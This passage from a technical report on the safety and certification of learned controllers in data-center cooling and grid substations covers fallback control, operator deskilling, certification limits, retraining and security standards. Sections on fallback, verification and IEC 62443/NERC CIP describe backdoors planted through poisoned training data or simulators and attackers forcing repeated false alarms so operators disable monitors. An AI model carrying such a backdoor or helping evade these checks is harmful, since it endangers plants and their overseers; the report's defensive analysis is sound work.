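On electricity grids, protection relays perform many of these safety functions. A relay measures the current or voltage on a line or machine and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, whatever a supervisory controller has requested. Relays also protect the grid as a whole through under-frequency load shedding. When a shortage of generation lowers the frequency, they disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their supply.

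Utilities coordinate the settings of these devices across the grid but don't usually assign each one a SIL. Many relays are now networked computers, so an attacker who gains access to the workstation used to configure them could disable them as well.

A grid also has no single safe state. Disconnecting a generator protects the generator but takes supply away from the rest of the grid. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, such disconnections set off further ones. A learned voltage controller that brought many plants close to their trip settings could make such a chain more likely, even if every relay worked correctly.

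In data centers, the nearest equivalent is built into the equipment. Processors have their own temperature sensors, and hardware slows them down or switches them off if they get too hot. Chillers usually have separate cut-outs for problems such as excessive pressure. False room temperature readings or bad setpoints from a learned controller don't change the thresholds at which these protections act. However, they protect individual machines, and owners rarely have a stated probability of failure for the whole set.

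### Hazards that a trip leaves uncovered

An SIS covers only the hazards that engineers identified in advance. Google's controller, for example, adopted an unexpected strategy of making extra-cold water in winter. In a plant whose hazard analysis considered only overheating, a strategy like this could freeze the pipes, and no safety function would prevent it. Trips also don't prevent slow damage, such as fatigue, that occurs while the plant stays within its trip limits.

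The SIS protects the plant by shutting it down, so it also causes loss of service. If a learned controller raises demands on the SIS from 0.1 to one a year, the plant shuts down about ten times as often, even if the SIS works every time. An attacker who only wants downtime could cause it by repeatedly pushing the plant to its trip threshold. Avoiding these shutdowns requires a fallback controller that takes over before the plant reaches the threshold.

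## Falling back to conventional or manual control

A fallback lets a plant keep running after its learned controller stops. The handover has five steps: detecting that the learned controller must stop, choosing what replaces it, transferring control, letting the plant settle, and deciding when to switch back.

### Detecting the problem and choosing a replacement

A runtime monitor triggers the switch to fallback control when the plant gets too close to a limit, but the learned controller may also stop sending commands. If it runs in the cloud and sends a command every five minutes, the plant can't detect a failure until the next command is due. Waiting for two missed commands, so that one lost message doesn't trigger the switch, takes about ten minutes. A "heartbeat" message every few seconds reveals a lost connection much sooner, although a controller that sends bad commands can still send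 heartbeats.

The best replacement depends on what went wrong.

| Fallback | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PID loops and hand-written rules | Software faults, lost connections | They may use the same false readings |
| Last safe setpoints | Short interruptions | They become wrong as load and weather change |
| A fixed output, such as fans at high speed | False readings | It wastes energy and may overcool the plant |
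| An operator | Slow processes, unfamiliar faults | People need time, practice and working displays |

Holding the last setpoints is reasonable when lower-level PID loops still control the temperature. If the learned controller drove the valves directly, the valves will not respond to changes in heat while its last command is held. A fault can begin well before anyone detects it, so the last safe setpoints may be older than the last ones received.

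### Transferring without a jump

Suppose a learned controller holds a cooling valve 70% open while a dormant proportional-integral (PI) controller holds a command of 20%. If software simply switches between them, the valve closes by 50 percentage points at once. The PI controller's output is

$$u=k_p\,e+I$$

where $e$ is how far the water is above its setpoint and $I$ is the stored integral term. Say the water is 1 °C too warm, $k_p$ is 5 points per degree, and $I$ is 15, which gives the 20%. The integral grows by one point per minute for each degree of error. If the water then warmed to 5 °C above its setpoint and stayed there, the proportional term would open the valve to about 40%, and the integral would need six more minutes to bring it back to 70%.

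Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer. While the PI controller is dormant, it keeps resetting its integral to match the live command:

$$I=u_{\text{live}}-k_p\,e$$

In the example, $I$ becomes 65, so the PI controller's first command is 65 + 5 = 70% and the valve doesn't move. Without this tracking, the dormant controller's command could have any value. An integral that keeps running while another controller operates the valve would climb from 20% to 100% in 80 minutes at an error of only 1 °C. The tracked value should be the command that reached the valve, since a safety filter may have changed the learned controller's command.

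A smooth start is the wrong choice if the live command is faulty. If a fault has nearly closed the valve, tracking starts the PI controller from that position, and the controller then corrects it slowly. An emergency handover should go straight to a safe output, as fast as the equipment allows. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) warns that opening a valve too fast in a shared coolant loop can cause pressure surges beyond what the pipes can withstand.

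The two controllers may also have different targets. If the learned controller held the water at 12 °C and the old rules call for 7 °C, the valve starts at 70% open but opens fully within six minutes unless the water cools. Engineers can prevent this by starting the fallback's setpoint at the current temperature and moving it gradually to 7 °C. They can't change the number of running chillers gradually in this way, because each chiller is either on or off.

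### Settling and returning

A plant may take hours to settle after a handover. Luo and colleagues allowed two hours after each changeover. While the plant settles, a rising temperature may mean the fallback is failing or only that it has not yet taken full effect, so operators need to know what a normal recovery looks like.

A steady temperature is not enough reason to return to learned control, because the original fault may still be there. Engineers can give the learned controller live readings and record its output without acting on it, to check whether it still issues dangerous commands. This test won't expose a backdoor unless the trigger appears. Engineers can then return control within a narrow range of actions and widen it later. If the controller retrains on live data, they should first remove any false readings from the period of the fault.

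### Plants that have come to depend on the learned controller

A fallback that worked when installed can become inadequate as the owner changes the plant around the learned controller. Phaidra's reported cut in temperature overshoot implies that returning to PID would make the overshoot four to five times as large. If the learned controller overshoots by 1 °C and the owner has kept a margin of 2 °C, the fallback would overshoot by 4–5 °C and exceed the temperature limit.

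Owners may decide against buying a spare chiller because learned control has lowered the peak load. The fallback's settings also go out of date when technicians replace pumps or sensors but don't retune the unused control loops.

Regular use of the fallback would reveal most of these problems. Running the old rules one day a month gives up only about 3% of the learned controller's savings. Some of those days should be hot or busy, since a fallback that works in mild weather may fail at full load. Staffing should be tested too. If one operator covers four buildings and each takeover takes 15 minutes, a fault in their shared software means the operator can't start on the last building for 45 minutes.

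### How quickly liquid-cooled computers overheat

*Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (McGlocklin, 2026) lists controller failures among the causes of rapid heating and says that dense AI systems reach critical temperatures within seconds. But most published figures are for a loss of coolant flow. When only the controller fails, the pumps may keep running at their last speed.

A simplified version of the heat balance in *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* shows the difference:

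$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt}=Q-\gamma\,\dot m\,(T-T_{\text{in}})$$

Here $Q$ is the computers' heat, $T$ the rack's temperature, $T_{\text{in}}$ the temperature of the incoming coolant, and $\dot m$ the coolant flow. The constant $\gamma$ converts flow into heat removal, and $C$ is the heat needed to warm the rack by one degree.

A hypothetical rack produces 50 kW of heat and sits at 47 °C, with coolant arriving at 27 °C and $C$ equal to 150 kJ per degree. If the controller fails and the load stays the same, the temperature doesn't change. If the load doubles at that moment while the pumps hold their speed, the rack passes 60 °C after about a minute and levels off at 67 °C. If the pumps stop as well, it passes 60 °C in about 20 seconds and keeps heating up.

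In a 2017 experiment described in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia stopped both pumps in a liquid-cooled rack and timed how long the processors ran before slowing down to avoid overheating. The table gives the results for the most powerful of their three server types.

| Processor load | Coolant at 20 °C | Coolant at 45 °C |
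|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 25% | 82 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Idle | 353 seconds | 305 seconds |

Warmer coolant shortened the time at full load by about a third, which matters if an owner raises the coolant temperature because learned control seems reliable.

These processors were rated at no more than 160 watts. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals due in December 2025, asks for tests on chips of up to 1,000 watts. It contrasts the roughly 30 seconds measured on older liquid-cooled servers with thermal time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled ones. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second once the pumps lose power, but Vertiv sells backup power for pumps and gives no test data.

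The time available for fallback also depends on the type of cooling. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) estimates that after a pump failure, servers have only seconds before overheating if they are cooled by liquid that flows through metal plates on the chips without boiling. They have 30 to 60 seconds if the liquid boils in the plates, and minutes if they are submerged in a tank. Cooling equipment can take up to a minute to restart on generators after a power cut. An operator therefore can't act in time to save most plate-cooled systems when the flow stops, and even an automatic fallback needs pumps that still have power.

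Stored cold water gives operators more time. In *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, Wild (2026) modelled a power failure in a chilled-water network. With neither a storage tank nor backup power for the cooling, temperatures passed the recommended limits within seconds. Backup power for pumps and fans helped, but storage helped most. Wild also describes a site in Sydney where the returning water had become so hot that the chillers shut down again within minutes of restarting. A fallback plan that relies on restarting chillers should allow for a second shutdown.

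Operators can also reduce the heat that the computers produce. NVIDIA (2026) describes software that links computing and building systems and can automatically stop jobs and isolate the affected computers when coolant leaks. Similar software could reduce the computing load when cooling control fails.

### Operators who have lost practice

Even when a process is slow enough for a person to take over, the operator has to know how to control it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation removes the practice operators need to take over. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong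 and the task is harder than usual.

Operators who take over manual control need to know what the process is currently doing as well as how to control it. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly can't prepare this way. People also can't watch closely for rare faults, because their attention to a display on which little happens fades after about half an hour.

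The 1983 paper is an argument built on earlier studies, and the comparison of experienced and inexperienced operators doesn't measure how fast one person's skill declines. Published measurements from control rooms with learned controllers are hard to find. Many of these plants already had automatic control, so a learned supervisor may remove less practice than the first automation did, but it does remove practice in choosing setpoints and deciding which machines to run.

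Google's experience suggests how this could happen. According to Gamble and Gao, operators said the earlier advisory system had taught them new methods, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. Once the software acted directly, they no longer got regular practice in carrying out its recommendations.

Bainbridge recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach them how a process generally behaves, but training fast reactions requires an accurate one, and no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Training should therefore cover general strategies as well as set procedures. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response essential, and argues that the plant should not be built if engineers can't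 provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Manual operation after two attacks

Attacks on a Ukrainian electricity network and a Norwegian aluminium company show what manual operation can achieve. Neither involved a learned controller.

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional power distribution companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) says they opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. The attackers may have gained access as early as May 2014, through deceptive emails. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors.

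Insurance Journal (2016) reported that operators restored supply quickly by switching to manual operation and disconnecting infected computers from the grid. Restoring normal control took much longer. More than two months later, the companies were still running under constraints, according to Claims Journal's *Ukraine Power Grid Hack Was Sophisticated* (2016).

In March 2019, ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in some 40 countries. The company isolated its plants from the network and ran several of them manually. A week later, it reported that its extrusion business, which presses aluminium into shaped profiles, had recovered to 70–80% of normal output overall, but that one of the business's units was still almost at a standstill. Full recovery took weeks longer, and the attack cost the company several hundred million kroner.

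The lesson that carries over best to learned control is that a fallback designed to run for an afternoon may have to run for months while investigators examine the computers. It needs enough staff, spare parts and cooling capacity to last that long. Operators also need instructions and essential readings that don't depend on the affected network. For a similar reason, Bainbridge suggested wiring displays of the main process values directly to the plant.

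The Ukrainian recovery is less useful for judging whether people could run a fast cooling system by hand, because a breaker stays closed once an operator closes it, while a coolant valve may need constant adjustment. Norsk Hydro's experience is closer to that of a process plant, but its uneven recovery shows that sites within one company can differ greatly in how well they work without their usual computers.

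### Forced fallback and false alarms

An attacker may deliberately trigger the fallback by falsifying readings or blocking the learned controller's messages. If the fallback is sound, the attack mainly wastes energy. In Luo and colleagues' two buildings, returning to the old rules would raise energy use by about 10–15%. The attacker gains much more if the fallback is easier to attack, for example because it runs on a PLC exposed to the internet or because an operator has to rely on a falsified display.

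Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce needless switches but delay necessary ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $C_F$ the cost of a needless switch and $C_L$ the cost of switching too late. Switching is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_L}$$

Suppose a needless switch from learned control to the fallback costs $500 in energy and staff time, while a late one costs $500,000 in lost service. The plant should switch whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about 0.1%, even though most such switches will be unnecessary. If the fallback is clumsy and a needless switch costs $50,000, the threshold rises to about 9%, so the plant stays under learned control at much higher risk. A cheap, well-practised handover therefore improves safety because the monitor can trigger it earlier.

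This calculation leaves out how people react to repeated false alarms. Operators who see one every week may start to ignore the monitor or turn it off, which could be the attacker's aim. Repeated handovers can also wear out equipment. To limit both effects, the plant can always allow a switch to the fallback but require a person's approval to resume learned control after, say, the second switch in a day. An attacker could keep the plant on its fallback for longer but no longer make it switch back and forth.

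## Why certification is difficult: determinism, evidence and retraining

To certify a safety function, an independent assessor reviews evidence that the function will meet its requirements and fail no more often than its safety integrity level (SIL) allows. Engineers often object that a neural network can't pass this review because it is not "deterministic". The word covers four properties, and a network usually has two of them once its weights are frozen.

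### Four meanings of "deterministic"

| Property | Frozen network | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Same output for the same input | Usually yes | Random choices, parallel arithmetic, solver time limits, learning during operation |
| Bounded response time | Usually yes, because each decision takes the same number of calculations | A slow cloud connection, a solver with no limit |
| Predictable behaviour between tested points | No | |
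| Traceability to a requirement | No | |

Any value a controller stores counts as part of its input. A PID controller can give different outputs for the same temperature error if its integral term differs, and so can a policy with memory if its stored values differ.

The software around a frozen network can still make the controller's commands vary. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller tried a less certain action about one time in twenty, so identical readings could lead to different commands. Other policies calculate a probability for each action and use those probabilities to pick one at random. Developers can remove this randomness by making the policy always choose the most probable action.

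Parallel arithmetic is a less obvious cause of nondeterminism. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The difference is usually too small to matter much for a valve position, but it can decide whether a chiller starts when the two options have almost equal scores.

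A predictive controller may have to trade repeatability against response time. If its solver runs until it finds the best plan, the plan may come too late. If the solver stops at a time limit, the plan comes on time but depends on how busy the computer was. Stopping after a fixed number of steps largely avoids both problems. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, a problem that matters more when those systems take part in control.

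Engineers can't tell from a network's repeatability and speed what it will do with inputs they haven't tested. A proportional controller that opens a valve 40% at one error and 60% at a larger one will open it between 40% and 60% for the errors in between, but a network can give the right answer at both points and a wrong one between them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that a model's output can seem random in a complex environment even when the model is deterministic.

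Traceability is probably the hardest property to provide. In conventional safety software, engineers can trace each hazard to a requirement, then to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. In machine learning, training data replaces the written specification. According to TR 5469, developers who add data to deal with one hazard may weaken the network's handling of another, and they can't test the two separately. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that following the techniques in IEC 61508 is not enough, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

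Investigators can reproduce any decision if the controller is repeatable and the plant logs its readings, stored values and software version. However, they still can't trace the decision to a requirement.

### How much a trial can prove

Without traceability, an assessor has to rely more on measured performance. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

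$$\lambda_{95}=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours without a violation therefore support a violation rate of at most 0.0015 per hour, or about 13 a year. Their controller may be far better, but the trial is too short to show it.

| Rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one plant | Time on 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 2,000 | 83 days | 20 hours |
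| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |

One dangerous failure per million hours is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 for functions that act continuously. If one failure occurred during the test, the bound would rise to about $4.7/n$ and the test time needed on one plant to about 540 years. Pooling the hours of 100 plants is valid only if they all run the same version under comparable conditions.

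The calculation also assumes that future operation will resemble the trial. If 1% of a 2,000-hour trial took place in extreme heat, only 20 hours are evidence about operation in such heat, and the bound for those conditions is 0.15 failures per hour. The trial gives no bound on failures under attack.

TR 5469 suggests including rare, high-impact events in the test data more often than they occur in practice. A simulator can supply these events, and 3 million hours of operation is only 36 million decisions made five minutes apart. But the test results apply to the simulated plant, so engineers first have to show that the simulator reproduces the real plant accurately enough.

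Accuracy scores are a poor substitute for a failure rate because they don't show how many errors are dangerous. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, notes that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, far short of what SIL requires, though the two figures measure different things. A controller that is 99% accurate and acts every five minutes makes about 0.12 wrong decisions an hour, most of which may be harmless. To stay below one dangerous failure per million hours, it would have to make fewer than one dangerous decision for every 120,000 wrong ones.

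### What formal verification can add

Testing checks individual inputs, while formal verification covers a whole range of them. Engineers state a property, such as "whenever the inlet air is above 30 °C, the cooling command is at least 60%". The verifier tries to prove it for every input in the range or find a counterexample.

Take an invented network with two neurons that sets the cooling $u$ from the temperature $x$ above the setpoint:

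$$u=2+\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

Engineers want to prove that the cooling $u$ is at least 2 for every $x$ from 0 to 3. A quick method bounds each neuron's output separately. One output lies between 0 and 3 and the other between 0 and 2, which puts $u$ between 0 and 5. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because it combines extremes that never occur together. An exact method splits the range at $x=1$, where a neuron switches on. Below that point $u=2+x$, and above it $u=3$, so $u$ never falls below 2.

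Every such neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Verifiers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard test case for neural-network verifiers. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, and researchers have proved properties of these networks over wide ranges of inputs. Verifiers also work on much larger image-recognition networks, but usually prove only that the answer stays the same under small changes to one image. A plant policy may have no more neurons than an ACAS Xu network but ten times as many inputs. Published proofs for controllers in working plants are hard to find.

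Tools for verifying neural networks are still developing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered the contest, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems.

The main attraction of formal verification for a learned controller is that a proof over the full range of readings also covers rare combinations. Such a proof could therefore rule out a backdoor that violates the stated property, even if nobody knew the trigger, but not one that does harm in some other way. Showing that the plant stays safe requires a model of the plant as well as a proof about the network. TR 5469 describes formal verification as possible for parts of an AI system but hardly possible for the whole.

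### Retraining as a change to the plant

Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the result is in effect a new controller. TR 5469 applies the usual rules for modifying safety software, under which developers analyse the effect of the change, reverify the changed parts and anything they affect, and revalidate the complete system if the effect is large enough. Engineers usually can't isolate the changed part of a neural network, so they have to test the whole network again.

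| Earlier evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Timing and hardware tests | Still count if the network's size and software are the same |
| Operating hours and acceptance tests | Apply only to the old version |
| Proofs about the network | Need to be run again |
| Tests of the envelope, SIS and fallback | Still count unless the new policy operates the plant differently |
| Hazard list and test scenarios | Reusable after a check for new operating patterns |

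Daily retraining leaves too little time to collect evidence about any one version. A day without a failure supports only the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.125 per hour. An owner could instead gather evidence about the retraining process. If 300 daily versions ran without a failure, the same formula suggests that at most about 1% of versions fail on their first day. But this assumes that tomorrow's data resembles the earlier data, which isn't true after a sensor fault or a poisoning attack.

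Version pinning prevents unnoticed changes. The plant runs one approved version of the policy, and fixed versions of the software that runs it, until someone approves a replacement. Engineers keep the previous version so they can return to it. Pinning also lets drift build up, so the owner has to decide when an old policy has become riskier than a new one.

In a staged release, a new version first runs without controlling anything, then controls one plant within a narrow range, and later controls all plants. This limits the damage from a bad version but mainly reveals frequent faults. A week of operation on one plant supports a failure rate of 0.018 per hour.

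A pre-approved change plan sets the rules before retraining begins. TR 5469 calls this a model change protocol and recommends planning for events that can trigger a change, such as an anomaly. For a cooling plant, the plan could allow new weights but not new sensors or wider limits. It could also specify the permitted training data, the tests a new version must pass, and the results that would require a return to the old version.

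### How other industries approve changes

US rules on process safety, medical devices, aviation and nuclear power divide the work differently between the owner and the regulator.

| Field | Who reviews a change | Consequence for a retrained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety | The site, for every change except a "replacement in kind" | Each new version probably needs a review |
| Medical devices | The regulator, for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | Retraining within the plan needs no new submission |
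| Aviation | The regulator approves major design changes, while minor ones follow a simpler route | A new version is a design change |
| Nuclear power | The operator screens each change and sends some to the regulator | The operator has to estimate the effect on accidents and malfunctions |

The US process-safety rule applies to sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals, so most office cooling plants fall outside it. Under the rule, a replacement in kind must satisfy the original design specification. This is easy to check for a pump, but a learned policy may have no specification detailed enough to check a replacement against.

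Medical device regulation suits retraining best. Manufacturers can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Later changes that follow the plan don't need separate authorisation. A plant owner could write a similar plan, but many plants have no regulator to review it.

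Aviation rules make frequent updates harder, because developers have to show that a change hasn't invalidated earlier verification. In nuclear power, a US operator needs prior approval if a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of certain malfunctions, or could create a new type of accident. The operator would find it hard to rule out both effects for a retrained network without a good account of how its behaviour changed. The 2026 edition of the nuclear control standard IEC 61513 covers both new plants and upgrades to existing ones (IEC, 2026).

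### What the functional-safety standards say about AI

According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen reads the standard more strictly, as not permitting AI in a safety function at all. The difference may matter little in practice, since a developer who used a "not recommended" technique would have to justify it to the assessor. The entry also appears to concern AI that corrects faults, not learned controllers in general.

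TR 5469 offers a more detailed scheme that sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Works inside the safety system, with (A1) or without (A2) making automatic decisions |
| B1, B2 | Helps to develop the safety system but doesn't run in it |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
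| D | Is outside the safety function and too well separated to affect it |

A learned controller with a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) probably belongs at level C rather than level D. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, and a learned controller could do either. The scheme allows learning during operation only at level D, so an owner who regularly retrains a level C controller would presumably have to treat each version as a new, frozen product.

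*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a clearer case of level D. Its AI gives operators more information about a hydrogen leak, while an independent conventional controller runs the emergency shutdown.

TR 5469 also divides AI into three classes. Developers can build and review class I systems using existing safety standards. Class II systems need additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. A predictive controller with a simple model that engineers can analyse and verify might qualify as class I, even if its parameters are estimated from data. Deep neural networks are more likely to be class II or III.

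IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 that uses these classes. The draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, on the website of the UK standards body BSI, includes class I, and class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft for the software part also mentions class III, but BSI's text doesn't make clear whether the standard would apply to it. The main revisions to the software part include added requirements on regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to find out what a change has broken (IEC, 2026). IEC has also revised its guidance on "proven in use" evidence, which relies on a product's operating record.

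None of this is in force yet. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026 and has scheduled voting to close on 13 November. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

TS 22440 will turn much of TR 5469's guidance into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, engineers should use the first part together with existing safety standards. BSI says the series will also address how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Comments on the draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). Until ISO and IEC publish TS 22440, the new edition's route for class II will be incomplete.

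### Certifying only the envelope

The practical alternative is to leave the learned controller uncertified and certify the fixed limits, monitor and fallback around it. TR 5469 lists this arrangement among its recommended designs. Engineers can specify, trace and test these components in the usual way, however often the controller is retrained.

An envelope also reduces the evidence needed about the policy. Suppose the target is one dangerous event per million hours and the envelope fails to act once in 100 demands. The policy may then make a dangerous request once in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without such a request can support that rate. One plant would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, compared with 342 years for the evidence needed without an envelope. The calculation is valid only if the policy and the envelope fail independently, and the count of hours restarts with each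 new version of the policy.

Engineers can avoid depending on the policy's record by assuming it always requests the worst possible action. The envelope must then meet the whole target by itself, which may require very tight limits. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make a controller behave like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using AI.

A certificate for the envelope covers only the hazards the envelope was designed to prevent. It doesn't show that the policy saves energy, avoids wear while operating within the limits, or works well alongside other controllers on the same grid. Changes to the plant, such as installing computers that run hotter, can invalidate the certificate.

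## What IEC 62443, NERC CIP and the EU AI Act require

An owner who certifies only the envelope must still follow security rules and, in the European Union, a law on AI. To see how these differ, suppose a grid company installs a learned controller at a 345 kV transmission substation. Once a minute, the controller reads voltages and power flows and decides whether to adjust transformers or switch capacitor banks, which raise the voltage. It is meant to keep voltages in range and reduce energy losses. A conventional voltage regulator is the fallback, and protection relays work independently of both. Every week, the supplier retrains the policy at its own site on the substation's records and sends a new model file.

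IEC 62443 can apply to this substation in any country. The NERC standards apply if it is in North America, and the AI Act applies if a company runs the same product in the EU.

### IEC 62443 and the boundary of the system

The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the IEC develop IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The series is voluntary unless a contract or national law requires it. ISA recommends it as a flexible framework for industrial AI but notes that AI systems also face new kinds of attack.

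Part 3-2 covers the risk assessment. The owner defines the system under consideration, divides it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk to each, and sets its target security level (IEC, 2020). Zones are groups of systems, and conduits are the channels through which they communicate (Cisco, *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3*). The substation could have four zones.

| Zone | Contents | What an attacker there could do |
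|---|---|---|
| Protection | Relays | Disable the protection against faults |
| Control | The policy, the fallback regulator | Send commands or replace the policy |
| Records | Logs of readings and commands | Falsify the training data |
| Training, at the supplier's site | Training software, simulator, stored models | Plant a backdoor |

The owner's choice of system boundary determines whether the training zone is covered. If the system under consideration ends at the substation fence, the supplier's computers are outside it and the model file arrives through a conduit. The owner would then protect the file's delivery but not its production. Since the file determines what the controller does, the training zone arguably needs as high a security level as the control zone.

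IEC 62443 security levels describe the threat a zone should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, level 2 deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 similar attackers with much greater resources. Unlike a safety integrity level, a security level doesn't correspond to a probability of failure, so an owner can't use it as a factor in a hazard calculation.

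Part 3-3 turns the levels into technical requirements, several of which are relevant to learned controllers. The system must check the content of inputs that affect control. This would stop an impossible voltage reading, but not a set of small errors that each look normal. The system must also be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. This helps when the controller crashes or loses its connection, but a misled policy appears to operate normally, so something else has to detect the problem first.

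The product requirements of IEC 62443 are in parts 4-1 and 4-2. Part 4-2 covers software applications, embedded devices, host computers and network devices. A model file is part of the application that loads it, though it is not one of these products by itself. If the supplier treats the file as part of the application, the rules on software integrity and updates apply to it too.

Part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop products, including how they secure the development environment, manage outside components and test security. A training pipeline fits this description, since it produces part of the product. But the 2018 edition was written for conventional software and does not specifically require suppliers to trace training records, look for backdoors or compare the behaviour of successive models. A supplier could obtain a certificate that covers only its programming work, so a buyer should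 ask whether the certified process includes training.

### NERC CIP and the 15-minute test

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for companies that own or operate the high-voltage grid in the United States, and regulators can fine violators. The main rules apply to a programmable device if its loss, degradation or misuse could harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes of the device acting wrongly or failing to act when needed. A controller that acts only once an hour could therefore be covered if one bad command could cause such harm within 15 minutes.

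The substation controller would almost certainly meet the test, because a wrong transformer setting changes the voltage immediately. Owners can't take redundant equipment into account when applying the test, so a fallback regulator probably doesn't exempt the controller.

The supplier's training computers are harder to classify. If they stopped working, the substation would continue with last week's model, and if an attacker used them to plant a backdoor, the controller might not cause harm until months later. An owner could reasonably conclude that they don't meet the 15-minute test, even though they determine how a device that does meet it will behave. The test also leaves out slow damage, such as a policy that wears out transformer switches over several years.

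How much the owner must do depends on the substation's importance. Under CIP-002, each 300–499 kV line counts for 1,300 points. A substation is medium impact if it connects to at least three others at 200 kV or more and its total exceeds 3,000. With three 345 kV lines to three other substations, the total is 3,900, so the controller is medium impact. With only two lines, it would usually be low impact and face much lighter rules, even though its policy would have the same weaknesses.

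For medium-impact systems, CIP-010-4 requires a baseline record of the operating system or firmware, installed software, network ports and security patches. The company must authorise and document any change to the baseline, check that the change hasn't weakened the required security controls, and update the record within 30 days.

This scheme does not clearly cover new model files. If the supplier delivers the file as a new version of the program, the baseline changes every week. If the program stays the same and only loads new weights, the company could treat the file as data, and no one would review the weekly change. Even a full review covers things such as access controls and ports, not whether the new policy still controls voltage well. NERC's operating standards require companies to keep voltages within limits, but they don't specify how to test a retrained policy.

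CIP-013 requires the company to have a supply-chain plan for being notified of suppliers' security incidents and vulnerabilities, verifying that software is genuine and unaltered, and controlling suppliers' remote access. CIP-005 also requires the company to be able to detect and disable a supplier's remote sessions. These rules make it harder to tamper with a finished model file, but they don't cover the origin of the training data or simulator. A supplier that unknowingly used a poisoned simulator, like the one in the Daze attack, could deliver a genuine, unaltered file that contains a backdoor.

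Sending records to the supplier also raises a problem under CIP-011, which protects information that someone could use to threaten a covered system. Detailed network diagrams probably qualify, but the status of voltage logs and model weights is less clear. Pan and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, because an attacker with a good simulation of the grid could prepare attacks on one agent by practising on another.

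In 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. White papers don't create obligations, so a company can't rely on this one to settle whether a model file belongs in the baseline.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers the controller

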